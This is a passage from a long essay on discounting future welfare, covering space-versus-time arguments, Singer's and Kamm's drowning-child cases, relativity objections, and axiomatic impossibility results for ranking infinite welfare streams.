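A standard rate is still a reasonable shortcut for routine spending, where most benefits arrive within decades and a full forecast would not be worth the effort. For decisions that affect the very long run, planners should estimate how long each effect will last.

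In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord looks for choices on which people can agree whatever their views on discounting. For example, a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a permanent 1% loss of all welfare reduce expected value by the same amount at any discount rate, because each removes 1% of the expected value of every future year. A planner who could prevent only one of them wouldn't need to settle on a rate first.

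## Whether distance in space matters

Almost nobody who discounts welfare over time also discounts it over space. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit uses this to argue against the yearly discount rate. He notes that distance in space is often correlated with things that matter morally. People often live in the same building as their family, and closer to most of their fellow citizens than to foreigners. Yet nobody concludes that we may care less about the effects of our acts "at a rate of n percent per yard", and Parfit thinks a rate per year is just as unjustified.

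At 1% per yard, someone a mile away would count for about one 44-millionth as much as someone at arm's length. A lower rate produces the same problem at greater distances. If people on the opposite side of the Earth counted for half, an astronaut on the Moon would count for about 1/600,000. *The Ethics of Outer Space* (Baum, 2016) describes the extreme case, in which only welfare on Earth has value and astronauts' lives have none until they return to Earth.

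Spelled out, Parfit's comparison gives this argument.

1. Welfare doesn't count for less merely because it is farther away in space.
2. Distance in time is like distance in space in every respect that affects how much welfare counts.
3. So welfare doesn't count for less merely because it comes later.

Anyone who discounts for time itself has to reject one of the premises. Some philosophers think nearness in space matters, at least to what people owe each other, and some think time and space are too different for the comparison to work.

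### The child in the pond

The debate about nearness began with an example Peter Singer published in 1972. You are walking past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. Singer held that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, so people in rich countries have similarly strong duties to children dying of poverty abroad.

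Most people don't live as if distance were morally irrelevant. Hartford (2021), in *Fellow Strangers*, compares a child drowning in a nearby pond with an email that asks for $50 to save a child in Yemen. She stipulates that the money would save the child, yet many people would still think it permissible to delete the email but monstrous to walk past the drowning child.

The two cases differ in more than distance. We usually know less about suffering far away, and we are less sure that our help will work. Baum carries his neighbour's groceries but not those of someone in another city, simply because he can do more good next door. This difference in ability can also favour distant people, since $50 buys much more in a poor country than in a rich one.

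Neighbours also share institutions, such as a fire service they all pay for and elections they all vote in, which may give them special duties to one another. Hartford points out that countries near a crisis seem to have the strongest obligations to refugees, and that people make dangerous journeys to get close enough to have a claim. But a state's duty to someone at its border comes largely from asylum law and its control of that border. The duty would be the same whether the border was 50 or 5,000 miles from the capital.

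The number of people who could help also differs, since you may be alone at the pond while thousands receive the email. Beard and Kaczmarek thought that a duty to help is stronger when fewer others could take over, but Singer denied that idle bystanders make it any more acceptable to let the child drown. Finally, the sight of a drowning child is more vivid than an email. The philosopher Peter Unger thinks that this vividness explains much of our reaction but has no moral importance.

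Frances Kamm, the best-known defender of the view that nearness matters, designed a version of the example that removes most of these differences. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* presents her near case alongside Singer's original. In Kamm's near case, you are visiting a foreign country and pass a pond where many children are drowning. Only you can see them, and you can save one by putting $500 into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. In the far case, you alone know about a pond in a distant part of the country, and the same machine would save a child there. In both cases you have the same knowledge and power to help, and you share no institutions with the children. Kamm still thinks the duty is stronger in the near case, even if both groups' need is equally vivid.

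According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, she explains this by saying that what is close "looms larger" from a human point of view. In her view, morality allows people to act from that point of view instead of an impartial one, but those who do acquire strong duties to whoever is near them.

It's hard to know how much to trust the judgement behind this. If you could watch the distant children on live video, it's far from obvious that keeping your $500 would trouble your conscience less than it would at the pond's edge. Kamm's explanation also gives little support to a discount rate. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) describes the usual question as whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers just because they are physically near. Someone can answer yes and still agree that every child's life is equally valuable, which is all the premise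 about space requires. The example doesn't suggest a rate per mile either. Moving the distant pond from 500 miles away to 5,000 probably wouldn't change anyone's verdict, but a constant rate that halved the weight over the first 500 miles would leave only about a thousandth of it at 5,000.

Hartford suggests that distance may affect how much we blame people rather than what they ought to do. This distinction helps answer a common objection to Singer. If distance is irrelevant and $3,500 saves a life abroad, someone carrying $7,000 worth of equipment that the water would destroy could apparently do better by leaving a drowning child, selling the equipment and saving two people elsewhere. Singer's defenders can reply that someone who calmly walked on might do more good and still show a frightening lack of concern for the child.

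### Whether time is like space

The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that people, places and times should not all be treated alike. He thinks that what happens to people should sometimes take priority over how welfare is spread across places and times, and that times should sometimes take priority over places. He also sees value in good lives continuing through many periods.

Suppose either ten billion people could live in the same century, after which humanity would die out, or a billion could live in each of ten successive centuries. Many people would prefer the longer history, even if everyone's life were equally long and good. Far fewer would care whether ten billion people living at the same time were all on one planet or spread over ten.

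If Temkin is right, showing that distance in space doesn't matter won't settle whether distance in time does. But his view doesn't support a positive δ, because it favours having good lives at many different times, while discounting makes lives count for less the later they come. Someone who thinks time is special still has to explain why that makes later people count for less.

Lloyd thinks we owe more to people whose regions of moral concern overlap more with our own. He argues that this explains why the duty to save lives weakens with distance in time but not with distance in space.

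Suppose Kim and Lee would both die at the same moment next year, but Jo can act now to save one of them. Kim lives nearby and Lee lives far away.

1. Jo's help can reach Kim by next year. Anything Kim could affect after that, Jo can therefore affect now, if only by sending Kim a message. So Kim's whole region lies inside Jo's.
2. The same is true of Lee, because Jo's help can reach Lee in time too.
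3. Kim's and Lee's regions start at the same moment, so they have the same size and shape and differ only in where they are centred.
4. Jo's region therefore overlaps equally with each of theirs, and Jo has no reason to favour Kim.

If Lee's life were instead in danger ten years from now, Lee's region at that point would leave out everything that Kim could have affected in the nine years between. It would overlap less with Jo's, and Jo's duty to Lee would be weaker.

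This answers Parfit's comparison without a special exemption for space. But like Lloyd's account, it lacks a satisfactory measure of overlap when the future is very long or endless.

Lloyd also admits an exception for what he calls "spooky" effects, which affect someone's interests without physically reaching the person. Some philosophers think that destroying an artist's work after her death makes the life she led go worse. If they are right, Jo could act now to protect the interests that two artists have today, one nearby and one far away. Jo can't physically reach the distant artist today, so that artist's region is only partly inside Jo's and overlaps it less than the nearby artist's region does. Jo would then have a stronger duty to protect the nearer artist's work.

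Lloyd thinks this should not bother anyone, because the effect is tiny at the distances people deal with. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and he calculates that a spooky duty to someone there would lose less weight than a duty to a next-door neighbour four seconds from now. At 1% a year, four seconds reduce a duty's weight by about a billionth. He adds that someone who dislikes even this much spatial discounting can deny that spooky duties exist, or deny that they weaken with time.

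The effect is no longer minute between stars. If an artist lives 100 light-years from Jo, signals from the two of them could meet halfway after 50 years, and both can affect everything that a signal from that meeting point could reach. The regions they can affect therefore overlap at least as much as if the artist were next door to Jo 50 years from now. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the duty to the artist could have a weight as low as 0.61. This is still mild compared with discounting by the yard, but it would matter to a civilisation spread across the galaxy.

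### The objection from relativity

A discounter who treats time and space differently must also be able to tell them apart, and physics makes this harder than it seems. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, the time that passes between two events depends on the path taken from one to the other, much as the distance a car's odometer records between two towns depends on the road taken. At everyday speeds, the difference between clocks is far too small to notice.

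Suppose a ship leaves Earth for a planet 100 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light. By clocks on Earth, the trip takes 100/0.99 years, or about 101. The time that passes on board is √(1 − 0.99²), or 0.141, times as long, so the crew age about 14 years. With δ at 1%, the crew's welfare when they land has a weight of 0.36 if the planner uses Earth's clocks and 0.87 if the planner uses the ship's.

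The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a space agency can either install equipment that 100 crew members will need to survive the landing or use the money to save 50 people today. The crew count as much as 36 people today if the discount is based on Earth's clocks, which favors saving the 50, but as much as 87 if it is based on the ship's clocks, which favors installing the equipment.

Cowen raised the objection with a more extreme case. A spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light could return after millions of years with its crew hardly any older. He asked whether we should deny them the fuel to land safely because they would land so far in our future, and whether we should care less about astronauts' safety the faster they travel.

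A discounter could reply by choosing one way of measuring time and using it consistently. The table shows four options, with δ at 1%. It also includes a case involving twins. One stays on Earth while the other flies to a star ten light-years away and straight back at 99% of the speed of light. When they meet again, the twin who stayed has aged 20.2 years and the traveller 2.8, and both need the same operation.

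| How the planner measures time | Crew landing on the planet | Twin who travelled | Twin who stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The planner's clock, on Earth | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The clock of the person who benefits | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Steady travel from the choice to the benefit | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Time since the Big Bang | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Measuring time by the clock of the person who benefits deals with Cowen's astronauts, but it treats the twins unequally. The planner would have to favour the twin who had travelled, even though both are in the same hospital on the same day with the same illness. It is also unclear how to apply this option to someone who doesn't exist yet, such as a child born on the planet after the ship arrives, because she had no clock running when the planner chose.

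Using the planner's own clock avoids both problems but makes the weights depend on how fast the planner is moving. Suppose a captain flies past Earth at 99% of the speed of light, towards the planet, just as a planner on Earth makes a decision. Both are considering two rescues 200 years from now by Earth's clocks, one on Earth and one on the planet. The planner on Earth gives them equal weight. By the captain's measurements, the rescue on Earth is about 1,418 years away and the one on the planet about 716, so the captain counts a life on the planet for about 1,100 lives on Earth. The two know the same facts, are in almost the same place and use the same δ. Their weights differ only because the captain is moving, which does not justify favouring people on the planet in the way that being a parent can justify favouring one's own child.

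Physicists can also calculate how much time would pass on a clock that moved at a steady speed from the place and moment of the choice to the place and moment of the benefit. Every observer gets the same answer, whatever their speed. But for benefits on the same Earth date, the clock shows less time the farther away the benefit is, because it has to travel faster to get there. If the planner discounted by this clock's time, someone on Earth in 101 years would have a weight of 0.36, and someone on the planet at that date would have a weight of 0.87. The planner would have to care more about people because they were far away, the reverse of the absurdity Parfit described.

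Time since the Big Bang is probably the best choice. Cosmologists measure it with imagined clocks that move with the average expansion of the universe, so planners and captains can agree on a date. Near Earth, it passes at almost the same rate as ordinary time. Its drawback is that the crew, who have aged 14 years, get a century's worth of discounting. A discounter would also have to explain why the average motion of distant galaxies should determine how much a person's welfare counts.

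This is awkward for anyone who thinks that time itself matters, though it doesn't make discounting incoherent. Lloyd mentions the objection and leaves it for future work. Mogensen's discounting for kinship is much less exposed to it, because it depends on family ties rather than years, and the returning astronauts are still our contemporaries' sons and daughters. Hazard rates cause no difficulty, because a planner can calculate each risk separately. The risk that the ship's engine wears out depends mostly on time aboard, and the risk that a war on Earth cuts off the crew's support depends on time on Earth. If δ is zero, a person's welfare has a weight of 1 whichever clock is used.

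### Places nobody can reach

Nothing done on Earth can help or harm anyone who is far enough away. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit of what can be affected from here at a current distance of 16.5 billion light-years, and calls everything within it the affectable universe.

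The part of the universe we can still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. We can observe regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light-years away because their light set out when they were much closer. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary of the affectable region at a redshift of about 1.8, where light reaching us has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond that boundary.

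Distant beings can matter morally even if we cannot reach them. Ord estimates that about three galaxies pass beyond our reach every year. If one of them had inhabitants, their pain would hurt as much the day after the crossing as it did the day before. Nobody on Earth would still have a duty to help them, because helping would be impossible, just as nobody now has a duty to prevent the Second World War.

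How far we can reach also depends on technology. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could get only a tenth as far, so they could reach about a thousandth of the volume, or some 20 million galaxies. It makes more sense to say that a faster engine would let us help people who already mattered than to say that it would make their lives more valuable, which would follow if people's moral weight depended on being within reach.

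People on Earth could get a reply to a signal only from places within half the radius, about 8.25 billion light-years. Between there and the boundary, they could in principle send help but could never learn whether it had worked. That would make such projects very hard to plan, and a careful planner would give them a lower chance of success, but it is no reason to also discount the beneficiaries' welfare for distance.

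For decisions made today, it often makes no difference whether a planner thinks that people beyond the boundary don't count or that they count fully but are out of reach. (If space is infinite, someone might still want spatial weights to keep the total finite, but that is a mathematical reason, not a moral one.) The two views can lead to different decisions if the boundary moves. Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, and recent observations have put this in some doubt. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, Gialamas (2026) fits the data with a model in which dark energy weakens. Given the data and starting assumptions he adopts, there is a 93.8% probability that the model's expansion eventually reverses and the universe collapses. The limits of our influence would then have to be recalculated. If they lay farther away, a planner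 who counted distant people fully would have more people to help, while one who gave them no weight would see no reason to help them.

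## Whether an endless future forces us to discount

Someone who rejects every moral argument for a positive δ might still adopt a positive δ so that the totals for endless futures can be compared. According to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, Arrow accepted this argument, "perhaps rather reluctantly".

Economists represent an endless future as a stream, an infinite list with one number for the welfare of each generation. After n generations, the running totals of the streams (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) are 2n and n. Both totals grow without limit, so both sums are infinite and neither is larger. If each generation gets 99% of the weight of the one before, the first stream is worth 200 and the second 100.

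But we can tell that the first stream is better without a discount rate, because every generation is better off in it. Adding fails here, but another rule might rank streams sensibly while still treating all generations equally. Since 1960, economists have looked for one by stating conditions it should meet and proving which of them are compatible.

In the table, x ≽ y means that stream x is at least as good as stream y, x ≻ y means that x is better than y, and x ~ y means that they are equally good. The letters a, b, c and d each stand for the welfare of a single generation, and z stands for everything that follows.

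| Condition | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Any two streams can be compared | x ≽ y or y ≽ x |
| Strong Pareto | If some generations are better off and none worse off, the stream is better | If x_t ≥ y_t for every t and x_t > y_t for some t, then x ≻ y |
| Weak Pareto | If every generation is better off, the stream is better | If x_t > y_t for every t, then x ≻ y |
| Finite anonymity | Swapping the welfare of two generations changes nothing | (a, b, z) ~ (b, a, z), and likewise for any other pair |
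| Continuity | Tiny changes in a stream can't overturn a clear ranking | If every x^k ≽ y and the x^k get ever closer to x, then x ≽ y (and the same with ≼) |
| Sensitivity | The first generation's welfare sometimes matters | (a, z) ≻ (b, z) for some a, b and z |
| Separability | How options for some generations compare doesn't depend on the rest | If (a, b, z) ≽ (c, d, z) for one z, then for every z, and likewise for the first generation alone and for all later ones |
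| Stationarity | Removing a first generation that both streams share doesn't change their ranking | (a, x) ≽ (a, y) exactly when x ≽ y |

In the continuity condition, two streams are "closer" when the largest welfare gap for any single generation is smaller. Two streams are within 0.01 of each other if no generation's welfare differs by more than 0.01, even if infinitely many generations differ by that much.

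### Koopmans and the case for impatience

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that continuity, sensitivity, separability and stationarity, together with the existence of a best and a worst stream, imply impatience for broad classes of streams. Impatience here means preferring to have the higher of two welfare levels earlier.

Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a sharper version that Koopmans published in 1972. It replaces the best and worst streams with a mild condition, that a stream is at least as good as another if every generation is at least as well off. For streams that stay within fixed limits, the only rankings that satisfy all five conditions are those given by

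D(x) = (1 − β) × [u(x_1) + βu(x_2) + β²u(x_3) + ...]

where x_t is now generation t's consumption, u turns consumption into welfare, and β is strictly between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting. A β of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1% per generation, and the factor (1 − β) makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose u(x) = x. Separability lets a planner score each generation separately and add the scores. Stationarity makes the ratio between successive generations' weights constant, so the weights are 1, β, β² and so on. Both conditions allow β to be 1, which would mean no discounting.

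Suppose β is 1, and take the stream (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). Giving 0.01 to each of the first 200 generations and nothing to anyone else is better, because the total is 2. Giving 0.001 to each of the first 2,000 is also better, as is giving 0.0001 to each of the first 20,000. These streams get closer and closer to (0, 0, 0, ...), since the most any generation receives shrinks toward zero. By continuity, (0, 0, 0, ...) must be at least as good as (1, 0, 0, ...), so the first generation's welfare wouldn't matter, which contradicts sensitivity. A β above 1 leads to the same contradiction, because the later gains would count for even more.

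The argument for discounting therefore depends mostly on continuity, which an impartial planner has good reason to reject. Continuity requires a benefit of 0.001 per generation to count for almost nothing in total, however many generations receive it. Someone who adds up welfare at equal weights thinks that 2,000 such benefits are worth twice as much as a benefit of 1 to one generation.

Koopmans had an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but gave it up because of the mathematics. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, he described denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers replies that this assumes a future that keeps getting richer. If decline follows growth, the wrong done to distant generations may not be small.

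### Diamond's conflict

Koopmans's theorem leaves open whether a ranking without separability or stationarity could avoid impatience. Peter Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) showed that dropping these conditions doesn't help. Its best-known result, which Diamond credited to the economist Menahem Yaari, is that no complete ranking of streams with welfare levels between 0 and 1 satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

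In one example of the conflict, the first generation has welfare 0 in stream x and 1 in stream y. Each later generation has the same welfare in both streams, and every fraction between 0 and 1 is the welfare of some later generation. By strong Pareto, y is better.

We can rearrange x so that the first generation gets the 0.9 that some later generation has, that generation gets the 0.8 that another has, and so on, until the generation that had 0.1 gets the first generation's 0. Only ten generations have changed places, so by finite anonymity the new stream is exactly as good as x. No generation in it is more than 0.1 worse off than in y. With a thousand smaller steps, no generation is more than 0.001 worse off. Streams as good as x can therefore come arbitrarily close to y, so continuity requires x to be at least as good as y.

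The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel later showed that the conflict remains even if strong Pareto is replaced with weak Pareto. Continuity is again the condition to question, and Lauwers points out that it depends on how one measures the distance between streams. If any two different streams count as equally far apart, every ranking is continuous, so the condition rules none out.

Diamond also considered a measure on which two streams are close if they agree for a long time from the start. On that measure, the stream with 0 for the first n generations and 1 for everyone afterwards gets closer to (0, 0, 0, ...) as n grows. Continuity then requires benefits to become negligible if they start late enough, which assumes much of what an advocate of discounting is trying to prove. Shinotsuka (1997), in *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, tried a third notion of continuity and found that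 the only ranking that satisfies it and treats generations equally never ranks one stream above another.

### Why there aren't enough numbers

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without requiring continuity, no function W(x) that gives better streams higher scores can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. This holds even if each generation has only two possible welfare levels.

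1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, and assign one to each generation.
2. Pick any real number r between 0 and 1. Let x(r) be the stream in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) has a higher score than x(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.
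3. Now pick a larger number, s. Everyone who has 1 in x(r) also has 1 in x(s), and so do infinitely many others, whose fractions lie between r and s. If the extra generation in y(r) has 0 in x(s), swap its welfare with that of one of these others. By finite anonymity the score of y(r) stays the same. Nobody is now better off than in x(s), and infinitely many are worse off, so x(s) has a higher score than y(r).
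4. The gap for r therefore lies entirely below the gap for s. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, no two gaps overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so W can't exist.

No score exists even if we weaken strong Pareto a little. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, adapted the proof to a condition that applies only when, at arbitrarily late dates, almost every generation up to that date has gained.

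Doing without scores isn't necessarily a serious loss. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, give the example of lexicographic rankings, which work like dictionary order. For instance, a planner might rank pairs of real numbers by the first number and use the second only to break ties. No real-valued score reproduces this ranking, but it is easy to apply.

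### Rankings that nobody can write down

In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking with both finite anonymity and strong Pareto exists. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, sketches the argument. Svensson first ranked a future x above a future y if rearranging finitely many generations in x would make some generations better off than in y and none worse off. This leaves many pairs unranked. He then used a theorem that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The theorem's proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many choices without giving a rule for making them. So a planner can't use Svensson's argument to find out how the complete ranking orders the pairs that the first step left unranked.

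Zame and the Belgian economist Luc Lauwers independently showed that no proof can supply the missing rule. Zame's argument uses probability. Suppose someone draws two streams at random, with each generation's welfare anywhere between 0 and 1. If the ranking is regular enough for probabilities to apply, the first stream has a definite chance of being better. Because rearranging finitely many generations never affects the ranking, a standard theorem implies that this chance is either 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second stream has the same chance of being better. They can't both be better, so the chance is 0, and almost all streams are equally good.

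Suppose we raise every generation's welfare slightly, by amounts that shrink fast enough for the raised streams to make up more than half of all streams. By weak Pareto, each raised stream is better than the original. This contradicts the supposition that almost all streams are equally good, so the set of pairs in which one stream is better than the other has no well-defined probability. The axioms that nearly all of economics uses aren't enough to prove that such sets exist without the full axiom of choice. Zame also shows that no ranking of this kind can be explicitly described.

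Zame also claimed that any ranking that treats generations equally must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen disproved this in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction* by showing that some complete rankings of this kind put one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. The mistake doesn't affect Zame's main results, and these more decisive rankings also depend on the axiom of choice.

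Lauwers (2009) reached a similar conclusion with a different proof in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*. Suppose every infinite set of whole numbers is coloured red or blue. For any colouring that people ordinarily define, there is an infinite set whose infinite subsets are all the same colour. A non-Ramsey set corresponds to a colouring for which no such infinite set exists, and proving that such a colouring exists requires the axiom of choice. Lauwers showed that any complete ranking with finite anonymity and a Pareto condition could be used to build one.

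Lauwers concludes that a usable ranking can satisfy at most two of completeness, finite anonymity and Pareto, and that rankings nobody can describe should not be used to decide policy. That seems right, because a finance ministry can't follow a ranking if nobody can work out which of two budgets it places higher.

### When rearranging people makes everyone better off

Finite anonymity allows only finitely many generations to change places. Allowing any rearrangement may seem more impartial, but it conflicts even with weak Pareto. Lauwers gives an example from Fleurbaey and Michel. The table lists the odd-numbered generations from right to left and the even-numbered ones from left to right.

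| Generation | ... | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | ... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stream x | ... | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 11/6 | ... |
| Stream y | ... | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 11/6 | 15/8 | ... |

Stream y gives each generation the welfare level that the generation to its right has in x. The same welfare levels occur in both streams, once each, so unrestricted anonymity makes the streams equally good. Yet every generation is better off in y. This can't happen in a finite population, because rearranging the same welfare levels can't make the best-off person better off.

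Unrestricted anonymity has a different absurd consequence when there are only two welfare levels. Suppose 99 out of every 100 generations have welfare 1 in one stream, only 1 out of every 100 does in another, and all the rest have welfare 0. Both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so one can be rearranged into the other, and unrestricted anonymity counts them as equally good.

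An intermediate rule allows infinitely many swaps as long as they stay within blocks of a fixed length, such as swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. This rule is compatible with strong Pareto unless the ranking must also be stationary. The rule makes (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) equally good. Removing the shared first 0 from the last two leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which stationarity makes equally good. So (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is also as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). This violates strong Pareto, because the first generation is better off in the former and nobody is worse off.

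Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, propose a different account of impartiality. Rearranging the people in two streams in the same way should not change how the streams rank against each other. This condition, permutation invariance, doesn't require a stream to be as good as its own rearrangement, so it is consistent with strong Pareto. It also applies when infinitely many people live at the same time and have no natural order.

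But it rules out completeness. Let A and B be separate infinite groups. In world 1 everyone in A has welfare 1, in world 2 everyone in B does, and everybody else has 0. If world 1 were better, swapping the two groups would make world 2 better, so the worlds must be equally good if they can be compared at all. World 3 is world 1 with one member of A lowered to 0. By the same argument, it is as good as world 2, and so as good as world 1. But world 3 is worse than world 1 for one person and better for nobody, so a planner who accepts both conditions has to leave some worlds unranked.

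### What the 2026 result makes possible

A score can still treat an endless line of generations equally if the Pareto condition is weak enough and the possible welfare levels are suitably restricted. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (October 2026), Dubey and Laguzzi use a condition called almost weak Pareto, which makes a stream better if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They show that a score with this property and finite anonymity exists if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no copy of the integers, meaning no list of levels that rises forever in one direction and falls forever in the other.

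The levels 1, 2, 3, ... pass this test because they have a lowest level, and −1, −2, −3, ... pass because they have a highest. Any finite set passes. The set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, fails because it is endless in both directions. The interval from 0 to 1 also fails, because it contains such a list: ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... The levels in Fleurbaey and Michel's table form another. When the levels contain no such list, Fleurbaey and Michel's example can't arise, and Dubey and Laguzzi's score is stationary and stays the same under any rearrangement, finite or infinite.

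For the levels 1, 2, 3, ..., Dubey and Laguzzi's score comes from a ranking in which the stream with fewer generations at level 1 is better. If the counts are equal and finite, the comparison moves to level 2, then level 3, and so on. If both streams have infinitely many generations at the level being compared, they are equally good. To turn this ranking into numbers, Dubey and Laguzzi use an infinite list of benchmarks and give a stream 1/2 for matching or beating the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. This works because a single list contains enough benchmarks to separate any two streams that aren't tied. Basu and Mitra's proof rules out such a list under strong Pareto.

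A simpler score, the welfare of the worst-off generation, already satisfies weak Pareto for these levels. But it gives (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) the same value, though every generation after the first is better off in the first stream. Dubey and Laguzzi's score ranks the first stream higher.

Their score is hard to accept as a guide to policy, however. It ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1000, 1000, ...), so sparing one generation a small loss outweighs an enormous gain to everyone who follows. It also treats (1, 2, 1, 2, ...) and (1, 1000, 1, 1000, ...) as equally good, because both contain infinitely many ones. Other scores may be less extreme, but all of them must fail to reflect some large improvements, as the next table shows. The table draws on Dubey and Laguzzi's summary of the field.

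| Who must gain, with nobody losing, for a stream to count as better | When an anonymous score exists |
| --- | --- |
| At least one generation (strong Pareto) | Never, if there are two or more welfare levels |
| Infinitely many generations | Never, if there are two or more welfare levels |
| A share of generations that stays above some positive level in the long run | Only if there are finitely many levels |
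| All but finitely many generations (almost weak Pareto) | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |
| Every generation (weak Pareto) | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |

How much this helps depends on how welfare varies. If it varies smoothly, no score exists for the last two rows, and Dubey and Laguzzi show that no complete ranking with finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto can then be described explicitly. If people can't distinguish differences below some smallest unit, and there is a limit to how good or bad a generation's life can be, a score does exist. An endless future therefore doesn't always rule out an impartial, numerical ranking, though it may still rule out an attractive one.

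### No dictatorship of the present or the future

In *Sustainable Development*, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky (2013) replaces equal treatment with a weaker requirement that neither the present nor the future be a dictator. The present is a dictator if, whenever one stream of welfare ranks above another, there is a date after which no change in anyone's welfare could reverse the ranking. Discounting has this effect when welfare stays within fixed limits, because discounted welfare after a late enough date adds up to almost nothing. The future is a dictator if only the long run matters, so that no change to any finite number of generations affects the ranking.

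Chichilnisky proved that some rankings avoid both dictatorships and characterised all of them. As Lauwers describes it, her criterion mixes a discounted sum with a measure of where the stream ends up:

W(x) = (1 − θ) × D(x) + θ × L(x)

Here D(x) is the discounted sum, L(x) is the level that welfare approaches in the long run, and θ (theta), between 0 and 1, is the importance of the long run.

Lauwers gives an example in which this makes a difference. A society lives off a forest and has two options. In the first, n generations live frugally at a welfare of 0.1, the next n cut at full capacity and have 1, and then the forest is gone and every later generation has 0. In the second, the society preserves the forest and every generation has 0.25. At a discount rate of 1% per generation, the best version of the first plan has an n of 80 and scores 0.3025, against 0.25 for preserving the forest.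 At 0.1%, the best n is about 800 and the score is the same, so lowering the rate only postpones the destruction. Under Chichilnisky's criterion, preserving the forest is better once θ is above about 17%.

In some other cases, no plan is best under the criterion. Suppose every generation has a welfare of 1, and any one generation can give up all its welfare to raise that of every later generation to 1.01. If weights fall by 2% a generation, the later gains are worth only 0.49 times the welfare given up, so the discounted part of the criterion favours delay. The long-run part rises by 0.01 whichever generation makes the sacrifice. Leaving the sacrifice to a later generation is therefore always better, but if every generation does so, the long-run gain never comes.

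A more serious objection is that the long-run part gives no extra weight to any one generation, or even to a trillion of them. If civilisation will eventually end, L(x) is zero for every plan and only ordinary discounting remains. The 10^45 lives in Newberry's largest scenario would then get no extra weight from θ.

### Which condition to give up

Discounting gives up finite anonymity but provides a complete and continuous ranking that gives every stream a score within fixed limits. Cleopatra's adviser illustrates its drawback. An impartial planner would do better to give up continuity first, because continuity makes tiny benefits to any number of people almost worthless. Since Basu and Mitra's proof doesn't use continuity, the planner must also give up real-valued scores, perhaps replacing them with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. Even then, Zame's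 and Lauwers's results rule out any complete ranking that people could use.

Giving up completeness is therefore the most promising way to keep both equal treatment and strong Pareto. The loss is smaller than it might seem, because a planner can still add up the differences to rank any two streams that differ for only finitely many generations. If a sea wall affects people for 200 years and nobody afterwards, the infinite future beyond that is the same with or without the wall, so it does not affect the comparison.

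Ramsey had found another solution in 1928, which Koopmans discusses in a paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. A planner can compare only an eligible set of plans, for which an impartial measure exists, if all the other plans are clearly worse. Ramsey assumed that welfare has a highest attainable level and added up how far each generation falls short of it. Shortfalls of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on add up to 8, even though total welfare is infinite. Plans that never get close to the highest level have an infinite shortfall, so the planner excludes them. This method treats every generation equally, but it works only if welfare has a highest level and some plan approaches it fast enough.

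If civilisation faces a constant risk of ending each year, the expected total of constant welfare is finite, so no further discount is needed. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern likewise derive an objective that weighs everyone equally when the size of the population is uncertain. But if there is any chance that the yearly risk falls to zero and civilisation lasts forever, the expected total can be infinite again.

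Koopmans's conditions don't support any particular discount rate because, as Lauwers notes, they don't determine β. They all hold even if β is only a trillionth less than 1, in which case a generation a billion generations from now has 99.9% of the weight of the first.

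## How fast weights must fall to give a finite total

Total value can become infinite if the future is endless or if the universe is infinitely large. An infinitely large universe would make the total infinite already, even if humanity died out tomorrow.
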